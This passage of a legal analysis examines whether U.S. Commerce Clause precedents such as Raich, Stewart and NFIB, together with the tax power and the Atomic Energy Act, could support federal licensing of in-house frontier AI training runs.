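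Even that might fail if the court looked at all training runs together. In a Texas case about cave-dwelling invertebrates, the Fifth Circuit refused to rely on the landowner's commercial plans, because Congress could then regulate commercial actors but not others who did the same thing. It upheld the Endangered Species Act anyway. *Turning the Endangered Species Act inside out?*, which compares the toad and cave decisions, explains that the Fifth Circuit treated the species as commodities and added up the economic effect of all harm to them. The government could likewise add the university's training run to everyone else's and argue that an exemption would undercut the whole licensing scheme. *Lopez* left room for that argument by noting that the gun ban was not an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity, and the government won with it ten years later in *Gonzales v. Raich*.

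## Gonzales v. Raich: home production inside a national ban

Unlike the gun law in *Lopez*, which was not part of a larger regulatory scheme, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers the making, sale and possession of illegal drugs nationwide. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let the government enforce the Act against home-grown cannabis that two California women used as medicine. The women wanted an exemption for something produced privately and never sold, and the company in the running example would want the same exemption.

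### Six plants in Butte County

California voters legalized medical cannabis in 1996 through the Compassionate Use Act. Diane Monson and Angel Raich both used cannabis on a doctor's recommendation. In 2002, federal drug agents came to seize the six plants at Monson's home. The county's district attorney called the federal prosecutor to object, and a three-hour standoff followed between the agents and local officers. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, reports that the agents then cut down the plants while Monson read the state law aloud.

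The two women sued to stop the government from enforcing the federal act against them. They accepted that Congress could ban the drug trade and argued only that the ban could not reach their own conduct, which involved no sale and crossed no state border. This was an as-applied challenge, whereas the challengers in *Lopez* and *Morrison* had attacked an entire provision.

The act is closer to a licensing regime than the word "ban" suggests. It criminalizes manufacturing, distributing or possessing a controlled drug except as the act authorizes, and it sorts drugs into five schedules with different controls. Doctors may prescribe morphine, for example. Cannabis was in Schedule I, where the only exception was for government-approved research projects.

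The women lost six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the majority opinion, and Justice Scalia cast the sixth vote for his own reasons (Lederman, 2005, *Raich Opinions*). Scalia and Justice Kennedy, who joined Stevens's opinion, had both voted to strike down the gun law ten years earlier.

### The majority's two steps

Stevens first asked whether the activity was economic. He used a dictionary definition of economics, "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities", which covers growing and smoking cannabis even if nobody sells it. Thomas (2005), in *Gonzales v. Raich*, objected in dissent that the dictionary was 40 years old and that others defined the word more narrowly.

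Under Stevens's definition, a training run is probably economic whoever carries it out, because it produces a model and there is a large interstate market for models. That would weaken the state university's argument, from the *Lopez* discussion, that its run is not economic because it charges nobody. The university could answer that weights are not a commodity like a plant, since most developers sell access to a model without handing over its weights. It could add that Stevens was discussing goods with an "established, and lucrative, interstate market", so the definition fits less well if nothing like its model is on sale.

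The second step came from *Wickard*, the case about wheat grown for a farmer's own use. Congress may regulate local production that is not for sale if leaving it unregulated would undercut the regulation of the interstate market. Home-grown cannabis could easily enter that market, so Congress could rationally fear that an exemption would leave a "gaping hole" in the act. Stevens doubted that California could keep its medical supply "hermetically sealed off" from the illegal trade. He did not require the government to prove that any of it had reached that trade, or Congress to make specific findings about medical cannabis.

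The women had asked the Court to consider only patients who grew cannabis for themselves under state law. Stevens considered all local cultivation and possession, because Congress had written the act to cover that whole class. *Raich* therefore supports counting in-house training runs together with all other frontier runs if Congress regulates them as one class. This does not answer the objection that the choice of class then decides the case.

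### Scalia's route

Scalia agreed with the result but relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, because growing a plant at home is not itself interstate commerce. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Thoughts on Justice Scalia's Wonderful Concurrence in Gonzales v. Raich* (2010) explains that, on his account, the substantial-effects test is an interpretation of that clause.

Under this approach, the government must identify a legitimate regulation of interstate commerce and show that the local rule is a reasonable way to make it effective, whether or not the local activity is economic. Scalia thought the Controlled Substances Act easily met this test, because home-grown cannabis is "never more than an instant from the interstate market" and looks the same as any other cannabis.

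This argument does not support a law on local conduct that isn't part of a wider regulation, which is why Scalia could vote against the gun law and for the drug law. He also accepted that Congress may not use the clause to override state sovereignty. His reasoning is worse for the university than the majority's in that a court could apply a license requirement to its training run without finding the run economic. It is better in that the court could do so only if the statute also regulated the interstate market in models.

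### The dissents

Justice O'Connor wrote the main dissent in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), and Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Thomas joined all but its final part. She thought the majority had turned *Lopez* into "nothing more than a drafting guide". If a narrow ban on guns near schools is invalid but a ban on possessing guns anywhere would survive, she argued, Congress has a reason to regulate more than it needs to.

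She also attacked both steps. She wrote that nearly every product has a homemade equivalent, such as charades for movie tickets or a window box for a trip to the supermarket, so a definition that makes all of this economic excludes almost nothing. She saw no evidence of the supposed hole in the drug act. In four California counties, registered patients made up less than half of one percent of the population. *Wickard* had rested on an agreed record about the wheat market, whereas Congress had supplied only general declarations about drugs, none of them specific to cannabis.

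O'Connor looked for objective markers that set a class of conduct apart. She did not want judges to examine each litigant separately, since almost no individual's conduct alone affects the national economy. California had created such a marker by writing separate rules for medical users, and had recently added identification cards.

A company training in-house would have trouble using her test, because nothing comparable separates its run from a commercial one. The hardware and methods are the same, and the only boundary may be the company's own decision not to sell. Her point about numbers also applies poorly, because a single developer with enough computing power could offer a model to the whole country, while a few thousand patients could not supply a national drug market.

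Thomas objected that the majority had made federal power depend on how Congress "packages legislation". As he read the opinion, Congress could ban home cultivation as part of a longer law but not in a separate one. He would have required an "obvious, simple, and direct relation" between the local ban and the regulation of interstate trade. He accepted that a general ban on local cultivation might meet that standard, because unregulated growers could swell the interstate market, but he objected to applying the ban to patients whom the state already supervised.

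### Stewart's machine guns

The decision closest to an in-house training run concerns a dangerous device that a man built for himself, rather than an ordinary crop like wheat or cannabis. Robert Stewart sold kits for .50 caliber rifles through the internet and a gun magazine. An undercover agent bought one, and a search of Stewart's home turned up 31 firearms, including five machine guns that he had machined and assembled. A 1986 federal law forbids possessing a machine gun unless somebody lawfully owned it before the law took effect. A court convicted Stewart on five counts.

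In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed those convictions 2–1. Judge Alex Kozinski applied the four considerations from *Morrison* and found that the law failed them all. He reasoned that possession is not economic in itself, and that Stewart's guns had not reduced demand for commercial ones because there was no evidence that he would otherwise have bought one.

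The government had pointed out that some of the parts had crossed state lines. Reason quotes Kozinski's reply that "everything we own is composed of something that once traveled in commerce". A licensing law that relied only on where the chips came from would face the same objection. Thomas made a similar point in June 2026 in *United States v. Hemani*, a case about a cannabis user who owned a pistol. But Reason also reports that two appeals courts have upheld the amended school gun law because of wording that ties the gun to interstate commerce, so the government could still expect similar wording to help a licensing law.

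After *Raich*, the Supreme Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's decision and told it to reconsider. Kozinski (2006), in *United States v. Stewart*, then upheld the convictions. He compared the machine gun ban to the ban on possessing cannabis, because each belonged to a detailed federal system for regulating a market. Congress could rationally conclude that homemade machine guns might enter that market and affect supply and demand. The court now considered all homemade machine guns together, so what Stewart himself would have bought no longer mattered. The Eleventh Circuit likewise changed its position on locally produced child pornography.

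Two parts of the 2006 opinion are especially useful to a government that wants to license training:

- **Unique products.** Supporters of Stewart argued that a one-off, hand-tooled gun does not hang over a market as wheat does. Kozinski answered that "fungibility is a matter of degree" and that buyers care whether a machine gun works. His answer weakens a company's defense that it trained its own model because nobody sold one as good. Commercial models may be no substitute for the company's model, but its model could still replace theirs if it reached the market.
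- **Later additions.** Congress passed the machine gun ban almost twenty years after the Gun Control Act of 1968. Kozinski held that Congress may start with a light touch and fill gaps as it learns. Thomas had read *Raich* to forbid such a supplement, while O'Connor had predicted that courts would accept one.

Kozinski upheld the law in *Stewart* because homemade machine guns could affect a market, not because they are dangerous. He would presumably have required the same showing for a harmless homemade product. A government defending a training license under *Stewart* would therefore have to present a stolen or released model as new supply in a regulated market, as well as a possible weapon.

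*Stewart* binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit, but those include the federal courts in California, where several leading developers are headquartered. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument that a later Supreme Court ruling on gun rights had invalidated *Stewart*, according to a summary from Willamette University (2012).

### Cannabis businesses try again

The drug act's ban on cannabis has become much less comprehensive since 2005. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Standing Akimbo, LLC v. United States*, a tax dispute involving a Colorado medical cannabis dispensary, and Justice Thomas issued a statement about *Raich* with the refusal (Thomas, 2021). By then 36 states allowed medical cannabis, and every year since 2015 Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to block state medical programs. Thomas called this a "half-in, half-out regime" and suggested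 that a ban on local use might no longer be necessary or proper. No other justice joined the statement, and it has no legal force.

Four cannabis businesses in Massachusetts made that argument in a lawsuit. They said that Congress had given up on controlling all cannabis, and that state markets with labels and tracking had shrunk the illegal interstate trade. Barron (2025), writing for the First Circuit in *Canna Provisions, Inc. v. Bondi*, rejected both points. The spending restriction protects only medical programs, and these businesses wanted to sell for any purpose. The court still had to decide only whether Congress could rationally expect an effect on interstate trade. Evidence about the state markets might persuade Congress to change the law, but it did not require the court to strike the law down.

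Barron also noted that *Raich* relied on the breadth of the drug act only because the patients' activity was non-commercial. Companies that grow cannabis to sell it are already engaged in commerce, so the government does not have to show that regulating them is essential to a larger scheme.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025 because the appeal did not get the four votes it needed (JURIST, *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws*, 2025). The refusal leaves *Raich* in force, but it is not a ruling that the lower court was right. A critic of *Raich* writing for The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) found the First Circuit's decision unsurprising because *Raich* was still in force, though he thought the health insurance ruling of 2012 might have narrowed some uses of the precedent. Barnett, who represented Angel Raich, asked the Court in August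 2026 to overrule *Raich* or at least confine it.

### What an exemption for in-house runs would let through

If Congress licensed frontier training and the sale of frontier models but exempted training runs whose models stayed inside the company, would that leave a gap like the one in *Raich*?

Theft of model weights is the nearest AI equivalent to cannabis leaking out of a patient's garden, and it is a bigger problem. Thomas doubted that a little diverted medical cannabis would affect a multibillion-dollar drug market, but a thief who copies a file of weights can supply everyone who wants it. Thieves can steal from a licensed developer too, but a license could require the developer to have protections for the weights in place before training began. An exempt company would face no such condition. Under rational-basis review, a milder alternative does not defeat the law, so a challenger could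 not win merely by showing that Congress could impose security rules without a license.

The company might also decide to release the model later, but this gives only limited support for licensing internal training, because the government could require a license before release. Without a training license, however, the government would lose the chance to inspect or set conditions during training. An exemption based on a developer's plans would also be easy to evade, since every developer would have a reason to describe its next run as internal.

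An in-house model's most direct link to the market is its use in building another model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A company could use 3 x 10^26 operations to train a large model in-house, then distill it into a small model with 2 x 10^25 operations and sell access to the small one. The small model would need no license because its training used only a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, yet much of its ability would come from an unlicensed run at three times the threshold. Filburn similarly fed wheat to livestock, some of which he sold. The in-house model can also affect the market by writing code or designing experiments for the next training run, though that effect is harder to trace.

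O'Connor would require evidence that these things happen often enough to matter, but under the majority opinion in *Raich* it is enough that Congress could rationally expect them, as it plainly could.

### Regulating training alone

All of this assumes that the exemption would undercut an existing regulation of the market. If a statute only forbade unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations, anyone could still legally sell access to a model trained abroad or publish its weights. An exemption for in-house runs would then weaken only the training rule, and it is circular to defend that rule as essential to itself. In 2006 Kozinski distinguished the school gun law on similar grounds, since it had not closed a gap in a comprehensive system.

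The training-only statute might still be upheld. Stevens wrote that banning the local manufacture of an article of commerce is a rational way to regulate commerce in it, and most frontier developers do train models to sell. The government could also point to the cost and industrial character of the training run. But Scalia's argument would help the government little, and the university would have a much stronger claim to an exemption.

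A broader statute would require a license to train and a license to release, prohibit the sale of access to unlicensed models, and set security rules for weights. Exempting in-house runs would weaken each of those provisions, so the government could use both the majority's second step and Scalia's route. Oddly, as O'Connor warned, a Congress worried about one company's private model improves its legal position by regulating everybody's sales. *Stewart* suggests that Congress could enact such a statute in stages, with rules on sale and release first and a training license later.

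The broader statute would be vulnerable if Congress added many exceptions. The company in the running example hopes to profit from its research, but the Court in *Raich* used "commercial" to mean produced for sale, and in that sense the company's run is non-commercial. The government would then probably have to argue that regulating the run is an essential part of a larger scheme, which it did not have to argue in *Canna Provisions*. If the statute already excused universities, defense contractors and favored laboratories, the company could borrow Thomas's phrase about a half-in, half-out regime and ask what harm one more exemption would do. Barron called the premise that a scheme must cover everything to count as comprehensive "questionable," but he did not have to decide how many exceptions are too many.

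## Tests of the commerce power since 2012: health insurance, company ownership reports and home distilling

Seven years after *Raich*, five justices found a new limit on the commerce power in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress may regulate what people do, but it may not order them into a market so that it can regulate them there. Lower courts have since had to reconcile the older precedents with that limit, and two of the resulting disputes involve rules that resemble parts of an AI licensing regime. These rules are a duty to register with the government before doing any business and a ban on making something at home for one's own use.

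### Acting and declining to act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to carry health insurance from 2014 or make a "shared responsibility payment" to the Internal Revenue Service. Because the Act also stopped insurers from turning away sick people, without the mandate healthy people could wait until they fell ill to buy a policy, which would raise premiums for everyone else. The government argued that uninsured people together shift large medical costs to others, and that going without insurance therefore substantially affects interstate commerce.

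Chief Justice Roberts rejected the mandate under the commerce power because a power to regulate commerce assumes some commercial activity to regulate. Filburn had grown wheat, but the mandate applied to people because they were doing nothing. Roberts's objection did not depend on the size of the effect on commerce. Congress may not regulate a person from cradle to grave, he wrote, "simply because he will predictably engage in particular transactions". He also refused to uphold the mandate under the Necessary and Proper Clause, because the mandate would bring under federal control people who had done nothing to put themselves there.

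Four dissenters, who wanted to strike down the whole act, agreed with him about the commerce power. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the remaining four justices, thought the distinction unworkable. Nearly everyone eventually uses health care, so in her view a person without insurance has made an economic decision about how to pay for it.

Roberts and Ginsburg's group upheld the mandate as a tax. Roberts looked at how the payment worked rather than what it was called. The IRS collected it along with income tax, it usually cost much less than insurance, and it would bring in revenue. Anyone who paid it had obeyed the law and faced no other legal consequences. By contrast, the Court had struck down a federal child labor tax in 1922 because it was really a penalty.

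Lawyers still argue about whether the commerce part of the ruling binds lower courts. No other justice joined that part of Roberts's opinion, and the mandate survived, so one can call it an aside. But five justices plainly agreed on the point, and the tax section, which Ginsburg's group did join, says the Court "today holds" that the Commerce Clause does not reach people who abstain from an activity. Even if that part is an aside, a lower-court judge who ignored the view of five justices would run a considerable risk of reversal.

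A licensing requirement for training can survive even if the ruling is binding, because it applies only to companies that choose to start a run of 10^26 operations, as the company in the running example did.

A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to build a mechanism for shutting it down, needs further justification because the company might never have done either. The government would have to present these duties as conditions on training, which the company can avoid by not training a model. Much of federal regulation imposes conditions of this kind. The wage law in *Darby* required a lumber mill to keep records and pay higher wages, which are also affirmative acts. A rule requiring a developer to hire outside testers would most resemble the insurance mandate, because it compels a purchase from a private seller. But companies with publicly traded shares must already pay outside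 auditors, and they took on that duty by selling shares.

The argument is weaker for duties less closely connected to a training run. For example, Congress might order every owner of 100,000 chips to build a shutdown system because such owners will probably train a frontier model one day. Roberts found no precedent for controlling people today because of "prophesied future activity". The government could answer that operating a data center is already an activity, and it would probably win. A law that required AI companies to do safety research on other companies' models would be much harder to defend. Several current bills contain testing duties, and Congress can avoid most of this problem by tying each duty to a run that the developer has chosen to do.

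### Registering before any sale

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 requires many small companies to tell the Treasury who really owns or controls them. Congress wanted to make it harder to launder money through anonymous shell companies. The duty applies even to companies that have never sold anything, so it is a useful comparison for a rule requiring AI developers to register before they train a model.

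A federal trial judge in Alabama held the act unconstitutional in March 2024. According to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit Upholds Corporate Transparency Act*, he thought Congress was regulating the "non-commercial act of incorporation", which he considered purely local. He also rejected the government's arguments based on Congress's taxing and foreign affairs powers.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed on December 16, 2025. Judge Andrew Brasher, a Trump appointee, focused on what companies do after they are formed. He read the act as a limit on anonymous corporate activity, according to the law firm Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled*. JURIST's *US appellate court finds corporate transparency law constitutional* quotes his conclusion that "by effectively prohibiting anonymous business dealings", Congress had regulated economic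 activity with a substantial aggregate effect on interstate commerce. Because the challengers had attacked the act as a whole, he did not need proof that each company took part in such dealings. The court also rejected a claim that requiring the reports was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

Other courts had divided. Trial judges in Oregon and Virginia declined to block the act, and the challengers appealed to the Ninth and Fourth Circuits. A Texas judge blocked it nationwide in December 2024. A Fifth Circuit panel suspended his order because it thought the government would probably win, but a different panel restored the order three days later. The Supreme Court allowed enforcement in January 2025 while the appeal continued, without deciding whether the act was constitutional. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling binds only the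 federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. It has also had little practical effect, because the Treasury had decided in 2025 not to enforce the reporting duty against American businesses and people, according to Accounting Today's *Appeals court breathes new life into Corporate Transparency Act*.

Brasher's reasoning would easily support a register of frontier developers, because a company preparing a frontier run is already buying chips, power and labor on a large scale, while a shell company may do almost nothing. Not having sold anything would be no defense. The Fourth Amendment part of the ruling offers less support for an AI register if it covered how companies protect their weights, since that information is more sensitive than an owner's name and address.

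The decision offers less support for a license, because Brasher's theory concerned companies' dealings with outsiders who don't know who owns them. He didn't need to decide whether making something and keeping it on a company's own premises is economic activity. A government defending a license for in-house training runs would still have to rely on *Wickard* and *Raich* to show that it is.

### Whiskey for one's own use

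The federal ban on home distilling tests the commerce power directly. Since 1868 federal law has banned stills in any "dwelling house" or connected shed or yard. Violations carry up to five years in prison. Distillers who work in other locations must register, get a permit and pay a tax, generally $13.50 on each gallon of spirits at 50 percent alcohol. Scott McNutt legally distills fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house and wanted to make spirits to drink. He sued over the ban, along with a hobbyists' association and three of its other members.

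In Texas in July 2024, Judge Mark Pittman ruled for McNutt and the association, finding that neither the taxing power nor the commerce power supported the ban. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints his opinion. On the commerce power, he assumed that home distilling affects the interstate market in the aggregate, and asked whether the ban served a comprehensive scheme like the ones in *Wickard* and *Raich*. The main federal alcohol statute requires permits, regulates labels and bulk sales, and forbids unfair competition. Pittman thought this was not comprehensive enough, because Congress does not set how much a distillery may produce and is not trying to support the market or abolish it. He added that nothing in the ban's wording connects it to interstate commerce.

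This reading would be a serious problem for AI licensing if other courts adopted it. A frontier AI statute would probably resemble the alcohol law, requiring permits, security measures and disclosure but setting no quota on models, so under Pittman's test it could not cover in-house training runs.

But Pittman's test is hard to reconcile with *Raich*, where the majority used a broad dictionary definition of economic activity that covers making whiskey. Pittman used the definition's wording only to measure how tightly Congress controlled the alcohol market. He did not ask whether distilling is itself economic. If he had, the breadth of the scheme would have mattered less.

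No appeals court has reviewed that part of his ruling. On appeal, the government defended the ban only as a way to protect the tax on spirits. Judge Edith Jones, writing for the Fifth Circuit on April 10, 2026, noted in a footnote that the government had forfeited the commerce argument, and struck down the ban on the tax question. Eleven days later Kethledge (2026), in *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury*, upheld the same ban for the Sixth Circuit, also on the tax question. The plaintiff in that case, Ohio brewer John Ream, later asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich*.

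| Court | Taxing power by itself | Necessary and proper to collecting the tax | Commerce power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas trial court, July 2024 | Does not support the ban | Does not support the ban | Does not support the ban |
| Ohio trial court, 2025 | Not decided (Ream lacked standing) | Not decided | Not decided |
| Fifth Circuit, April 2026 | Does not support the ban | Does not support the ban | Not decided (forfeited) |
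| Sixth Circuit, April 2026 | Does not support the ban | Supports the ban | Not decided |
| Supreme Court, review granted October 2026 | Not the question presented | The question presented | Not the question presented |

Jones and Kethledge disagreed about how a ban on home distilling affects tax revenue. Jones reasoned that the ban reduces revenue because it prevents the production that Congress taxes. If fear of evasion could justify a ban, she wrote, Congress could also outlaw home businesses and remote work. Kethledge replied that people who cannot drink home-made whiskey will buy taxed whiskey instead, much as Filburn would have bought wheat. He relied heavily on history, citing a House committee's 1867 estimate that seven-eighths of all spirits had escaped the tax, and evidence before Congress of stills hidden in cellars. He doubted that the same reasoning would justify a ban on home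 baking to protect a tax on bread, because people have dodged almost no other tax as persistently as the one on liquor.

### A license in aid of a tax

These opinions are the best recent guide to whether Congress could license training through its taxing power and avoid the commerce question. Suppose it taxed computation at $1 for every 10^19 operations, on runs above the threshold. The company in the running example would owe:

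- 10^26 / 10^19 = 10^7, or $10 million

Nobody would have to show that an in-house run affects interstate commerce. Congress could then enforce payment of the tax by requiring registration, meters on the chips and inspections. Distillers already follow rules like these, and must also give revenue officers keys to the premises. Even Jones approved of licensing distilleries, because a license allows the taxable product to exist.

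The tax argument is harder to make for a safety license, because officials must be able to refuse one. If an official decides a model might be dangerous and turns away a company that is willing to pay, the government gives up revenue for a reason unrelated to revenue, and Jones's objection would apply fully. Kethledge upheld the distilling ban partly because its purpose was "actually to collect revenue", and he had 160 years of evidence about liquor. There is no comparable record of people evading a tax on computation, and a month-long run on 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than a still in a cellar.

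Raising the tax rate until nobody trained frontier models would not solve this. Roberts warned in *NFIB* that a tax can become so punitive that it stops being a tax. A tax also lets a company train once it has paid, so it is a weak safeguard against catastrophe.

The tax on spirits attaches when the spirits come into existence, and Pittman thought Congress had no taxpayer to regulate before then. But he suggested that the ban would likely have been valid if Congress had taxed the capacity of the still, a method the House committee recommended in 1867. The AI equivalent, a tax on the capacity of the data center, would give the government a taxpayer and a reason to inspect before a training run began. Registration and inspection are probably the most that the taxing power can support, but they would still let officials learn about in-house runs that they had no power to forbid.

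### How secure the older precedents are

*Wickard* and *Raich* look secure in the federal appeals courts. The First Circuit applied *Raich* to cannabis businesses in 2025, and the Eleventh Circuit applied the same aggregation test to company ownership reports later that year. Judge Pittman's ruling is the only loss for the government in these disputes that still stands, and it does not bind other courts because he is a trial judge.

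The government's own conduct is less reassuring. The Buckeye Institute's *Supplemental Brief in Ream v. U.S. Department of Treasury* (2026) was still answering a government defense that included the commerce power in January. In August, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) told the Supreme Court that the government was no longer advancing that theory. The government did not concede that the theory was wrong, and it may simply have preferred the tax argument. But the precedents are of little use if the government will not invoke them, and a future defense of AI licensing would need the commerce power.

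*High court takes up challenge to 160-year-old ban on distilling alcohol* (Birle, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court will decide McNutt's case later this term. The case concerns tax, but the ruling could affect Justice Scalia's argument in *Raich*, because both depend on the Necessary and Proper Clause. The Department of Justice argues that a law need only be rationally related to a listed power, or at most "plainly adapted" to it. Jones insisted on "plainly adapted" and denied that the Court had ever replaced it with a rational-basis test. If the justices agree with her, it will be harder to defend a license for in-house runs as a means of regulating the models that companies sell. If they follow Kethledge and rely on the peculiar history of liquor, the decision will probably have little bearing on AI.

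## The Atomic Energy Act: a federal license for dangerous private technology

Since 1954, federal law has forbidden anyone in the United States to build or run a nuclear reactor without a license, even for private research. This is probably the closest precedent in American law for requiring a license to train frontier models. Congress considered the technology dangerous and required people to get permission in advance, even if they might never sell anything. It justified the requirement on grounds of both national defense and commerce.

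### A license to build, possess or use

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the power to license reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over that work in the 1970s. The central provision, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), makes it unlawful to "manufacture, produce, transfer, acquire, possess, use, import, or export" a nuclear facility without a license. The provision's phrase "in interstate commerce" applies only to transferring or receiving a facility, so a company that built a reactor on its own land and used all the power there would still need a license. A separate section forbids holding "special nuclear material" (plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium) without permission.

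The Act does not exempt research. It defines a "person" to include public institutions and states, so a state university needs a license for a small research reactor. But Congress told the Commission to regulate research and development reactors as lightly as safety and security allowed. Congress could treat the state university from the *Lopez* discussion the same way, with easier license terms instead of an exemption that would weaken the whole scheme.

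Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens face a similar rule. Under a 1996 law, a laboratory had to register with the government only if it shipped or received listed agents, such as the anthrax bacterium. After somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress extended the duty to laboratories that merely possess a listed agent. The law calls this registration, but it works much like a license, because the laboratory must satisfy officials about its safety and security and the FBI screens the people who will have access. Small quantities of some toxins are exempt, much as small training runs would be under a compute threshold.

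Congress thus moved from regulating transfers of pathogens to regulating what a laboratory keeps, which is like moving from licensing a model's release to licensing its training. Pathogens are also a better match for AI than uranium in one respect, because a thief can grow more bacteria from a stolen sample, just as a thief can copy a file of weights. But the pathogen rules list organisms already known to be dangerous, whereas a training license would apply before anyone knew what the model could do.

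### Possible damage as a link to commerce

In the findings at the start of the Act, Congress declared that the processing and use of nuclear material "affect interstate and foreign commerce". It went further in a later finding, declaring that the need for protection against possible interstate damage from nuclear facilities "places the operation of those facilities in interstate commerce".

Congress reasoned that an accident might cause damage in another state and treated that possibility as a sufficient link to commerce, without pointing to the sale of electricity or the purchase of fuel. This reasoning is close to the argument from catastrophe that is hard to sustain under *Lopez* and *Morrison*. A court today would not have to accept the finding, because under *Lopez* judges decide whether a link to commerce is sufficient.

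The nuclear version of the argument is still easier to defend than the AI version. If a reactor fails, wind can carry radioactive material over a state line without any further human decision. A dangerous model usually harms people in other states only after somebody steals or misuses it, though a model that escaped its developer's control would be more like the reactor. A commercial power station is also obviously connected to the interstate electricity market, so the government seldom needs the finding about damage, which would matter most for a research reactor that sells nothing.

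The finding concerns the operation of reactors, but the Act also requires a license to build one. An unfinished reactor without fuel cannot spread radiation. Congress controls construction because that is an effective way to control later operation, and this argument relies on the Necessary and Proper Clause. A training license would need the same argument if the main danger came from how people later used the model.

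The best-known cases on the Act concern what the agency may do under the statute. None of them decided whether Congress could require a license, so they do not settle how far this reasoning goes. Seventy years of acceptance would probably influence a judge, though it is weaker authority than a ruling.

### What the defense and treaty powers add

Congress also found that atomic energy is "vital to the common defense and security". The Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy, and the Necessary and Proper Clause lets it pass laws to support those powers. A law that rests on them does not have to regulate economic activity, which is a considerable advantage for licensing in-house training. If a foreign military might steal a model and use it to attack American networks, the government could defend a license that imposes security conditions without showing any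 effect on the market for models.

The Supreme Court has read these powers generously. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), it upheld federal rent control after the fighting in World War II had ended, because the war had helped cause the housing shortage. But it acknowledged that war affects the economy for years, and that a power to address every such effect could eliminate the limits on Congress. An AI license would raise the same worry, since almost any advanced technology has some military use. The defense argument would be most persuasive for a license that addressed the theft of model weights or military abilities such as hacking. It would add little support for a rule about biased or unreliable models.

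A treaty could be another source of authority. Early in the twentieth century, lower courts struck down a federal law that limited the hunting of migratory birds. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that flew between the United States and Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law, but the Supreme Court ruled against the state in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, quoted in the New York Times, reasoned that if a treaty is valid, there can be "no dispute about the validity of the statute" that carries it out.

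On that reasoning, if a treaty restricted large training runs, Congress could require a license for them even if the commerce power did not cover them. The United States has no such treaty, and two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve one. A treaty also would not remove First Amendment objections.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) left *Holland* in place but showed that some justices wanted to narrow it. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on a doorknob and elsewhere to poison her husband's lover. According to SCOTUSblog, the victim got a minor burn and treated it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and forbids possessing or using toxic chemicals except for peaceful purposes.

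All nine justices voted to reverse Bond's conviction, six of them because they thought Congress had not meant the law to cover her conduct. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the six, called it a "purely local crime." He presumed that Congress would not intrude on matters that states normally handle, as Bettauer (2014) explains in *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority*. Justices Thomas, Scalia and Alito would have limited the treaty power itself. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* notes that only Scalia and Thomas would also have restricted Congress's power to implement valid treaties. Nobody had asked the Court to consider the commerce power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

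A month-long training run on 100,000 chips has little in common with the doorknob poisoning in Bond v. United States, so Chief Justice Roberts's presumption against reading federal statutes to cover purely local crimes should not be hard to overcome. Congress could make sure of it by naming in-house training and the compute threshold in the statute.

### Permission to build, then permission to operate

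A company that wants to run a reactor has traditionally needed two approvals. The NRC first examines the site and the preliminary design and issues a construction permit, then reviews the finished plant before issuing an operating license. Congress has since allowed a combined license, but companies still use the two-step process. On November 9, 2026, the NRC gave Long Mott Energy a construction permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. The permit "does not authorize operation", as August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*.

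A regulator may hesitate to refuse the second approval once a company has spent heavily on the plant. Labor unions made that argument in opposing a reactor near Detroit. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Commission could issue a construction permit and leave its definitive safety finding for the operating stage. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, partly because he expected the investment to put pressure on the later decision.

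A license to train a model corresponds roughly to a reactor's construction permit, but a reactor's operating license is broader than a license to release a model. It covers any use of the reactor, even by a factory that uses all the electricity itself. If Congress copied nuclear law exactly, the company in the running example would need a second license before using its model, even for its own research.

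The first approval would also have to address more of the risk in AI than it does in nuclear power. A reactor poses no nuclear danger until it has fuel, so the NRC can stop a bad project after construction at no risk to the public. By the end of a training run, the weights exist and somebody can steal them. Mark and Scher draw on the NRC's accident prevention requirements and suggest requiring frontier developers to isolate their systems from outside networks and guard against anyone copying the weights out. Those protections would need to be in place before the run began.

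### How much Congress can leave to the agency

In 1966 a Florida utility applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that Cuba might bomb them. The Commission refused to consider enemy attacks and adopted a rule that applicants need not design against them. Siegel argued that the Act required the Commission to consider the danger, because it had to find that a reactor would not harm "the common defense and security" or public health and safety.

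In the D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), Judge Carl McGowan ruled for the Commission. He described the Act as "virtually unique" in giving an agency so much responsibility with so little direction on how to proceed. Congress had done this deliberately, because nobody could foresee the problems of a new industry. It had also set up a joint committee for oversight, which it later abolished.

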